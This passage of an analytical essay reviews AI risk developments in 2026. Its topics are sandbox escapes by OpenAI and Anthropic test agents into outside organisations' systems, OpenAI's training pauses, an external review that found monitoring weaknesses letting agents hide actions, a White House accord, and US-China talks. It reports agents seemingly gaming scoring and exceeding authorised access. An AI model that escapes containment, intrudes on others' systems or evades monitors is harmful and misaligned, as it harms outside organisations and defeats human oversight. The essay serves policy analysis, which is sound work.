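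The change is good evidence that a voluntary promise can give way to competition within three years. It is weaker evidence about the risk, because nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the old promise would have led to a pause in 2026, and companies paused some of their work that summer though no such promise required it.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Before releasing a model, AI laboratories test whether it can break into computer systems. They give AI agents, which are models that can use software and act over many steps, difficult tasks in an environment that is supposed to be sealed off from the internet. In 2026, several of these tests caused the kind of harm they were meant to help prevent.

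In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack, seemingly mainly to find out how the test would be scored. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its own models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

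Friederich's worry about geoengineering trials applies here, since a test can cause harm before it produces results. Defenders of testing can reply that a model able to escape from a laboratory would be at least as dangerous in public use, and that OpenAI and Anthropic learned something they badly needed to know. Both points are fair, but the people whose systems the agents entered had not agreed to take part.

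OpenAI says it responded by immediately stopping some work with its most advanced models in its research systems, and that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release while it improved security and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, though smaller ones continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also began rewriting its main safety policy.

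In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The August changes may have prevented other escapes, but they didn't prevent this one. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this time the company blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after fixing them.

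METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but as of late October the reviewers hadn't verified this. The review shows that outsiders can find mistakes a company has missed, but the public still has to take the company's word that it has fixed them.

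By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The number came from a broad review that began after the July attack, so it doesn't show whether escapes were becoming more common. A company can report more incidents even as its systems become safer. If the true number of incidents fell from 100 to 60 in a year, but better monitoring raised the share the company detected from 30 to 80 per cent, the number it reported would rise from 30 to 48.

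### Attempts to slow down

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step alone and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Neither company could take the other two steps by itself.

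Later that month OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to a Reuters summary of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI gave up some revenue, but a company might shelve any product that ignored its instructions, even without a campaign to slow AI down.

The two governments with the most influence over AI also acted. The table shows how the main pauses and agreements stood in early December.

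| Measure | Begun | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in training models for release | Summer | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest planned training run | Summer | Ended on 28 August |
| OpenAI's pause after the September escape | September | Ended on 1 October |
| White House accord with six companies | 29 September | Voluntary, with first deadlines at the end of December and January |
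| US task force on AI | 4 October | Recommendations due around February 2027 |
| US–China dialogue on AI | September | Spoken understanding on military use; competition continues |

All three of OpenAI's pauses had ended by October, and the September one had lasted less than two weeks. The pauses gave OpenAI time to repair particular faults, but they were too short to slow the industry much while OpenAI's competitors kept working.

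The repairs made during a pause matter more than the delay itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has a 5 per cent chance each month of a serious escape. A two-week pause avoids about 2.5 percentage points of risk, once. If the company also lowers the chance to 2 per cent a month during the pause, it avoids another 3 points in the first month afterwards and about as much in each later month. If the repairs don't work, the pause only postpones the danger.

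Signatories of the one-page White House accord agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The law firm notes that the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", has no formal means of enforcement and doesn't appear to cover the wider industry.

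Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a shift away from Trump's June order for a voluntary system in which the government would examine advanced models before release. None of the accord's four requirements limits how fast a company may develop AI.

The companies met officials again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January. They agreed only to "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. After two months the accord had produced a timetable, and it was too early to know whether the auditors would find anything or what a company would do if they did.

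Trump's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, may change more. In October it told the laboratories to report incidents, and Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". MeriTalk reports that the task force is considering making such reports mandatory. Its leader, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also rejected the idea that a company could blame its AI agents for acting on their own. A reporting rule would make mistakes easier to correct, but companies that expect punishment for each incident may look less carefully for them.

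The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the first meeting would take place by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two governments' published descriptions, which are almost identical, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and Beijing wrote "AI".

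Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. Before the trip, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent still listed the warning channel among the aims of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the talks, Bessent announced that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released afterwards included this. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump said he opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

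The agreement didn't slow the competition, and Bessent said it wasn't meant to. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A spoken understanding about military decisions may still help in a crisis if commanders know about it and follow it, but neither country has described a way to check whether they do.

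### Whether a delay is worth having

Landau-Taylor objects to slowing AI down even if the dangers are real. A delay helps only if society will be better prepared later, and he thinks American institutions are getting worse. Slowing AI by ten years might therefore leave it to a less competent government. He would rather improve institutions in general, which would help whenever AI arrived.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's thread about *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* replied that dangerous AI would probably cause a series of smaller accidents first. Slower development would give people more time between accidents to learn from each one and fix what went wrong. This could be true even if governments were slowly getting worse, because engineers would be learning about the particular systems they were working on.

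The events of 2026 support part of this reply. Accidents did happen, and they harmed outsiders without causing a catastrophe. They also led OpenAI to find and repair real faults. The second escape showed that the first repairs were incomplete, which is a reason to want more time between accidents. Landau-Taylor's objection is stronger against a pause of many years, because a government can change a great deal over years but hardly at all in two weeks.

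He also predicted that if campaigners persuaded the US government that AI was too powerful to leave to private companies, it would take over the research for military purposes. By December 2026 the government had left the research with the companies and asked them to police themselves. That doesn't refute him, because the government hadn't accepted the campaigners' view. Some politicians have, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who in November called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

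### Why changes in risk are so hard to see

Companies' behaviour leaves records. Anyone can read a policy and see that it changed, and OpenAI said why it stopped training and when it started again. As with nuclear war, though, people can't work out the risk from the fact that no catastrophe has happened. Suppose all the safety work of the past decade either halved the yearly risk, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, or did nothing, and that somebody thinks these are equally likely. After five years without a catastrophe, the chance that the work succeeded is

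0.99⁵/(0.99⁵ + 0.98⁵) ≈ 51.3 per cent.

This person has learned almost nothing from five safe years. Smaller incidents are more common and so more informative, but only if the number that people detect and report rises and falls with the number that occur, and if the incidents are related to the larger danger. A model that ends up on a government website during a test may or may not resemble one that could take power from humanity.

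It is easier to judge what would have happened anyway in some cases than in others. OpenAI's summer pauses followed directly from the July attack, and nobody else was about to halt its training, so the attack very probably caused them. It is much less clear that safety campaigners caused them. Any company whose product had broken into five other companies would have had legal and commercial reasons to stop, and the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, was also investigating several AI companies. Campaigners may deserve more credit for the fact that METR and Redwood existed and knew how to examine the systems. Nobody can tell how AI would have developed without OpenAI.

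The accord may eventually allow a comparison between the six companies that signed it and others that didn't. If the signatories' auditors find more faults and the companies fix them faster, that would be some evidence that the accord changed behaviour. The comparison would still be weak, because companies willing to sign may have been more careful already, and the auditors will work for the companies they audit.
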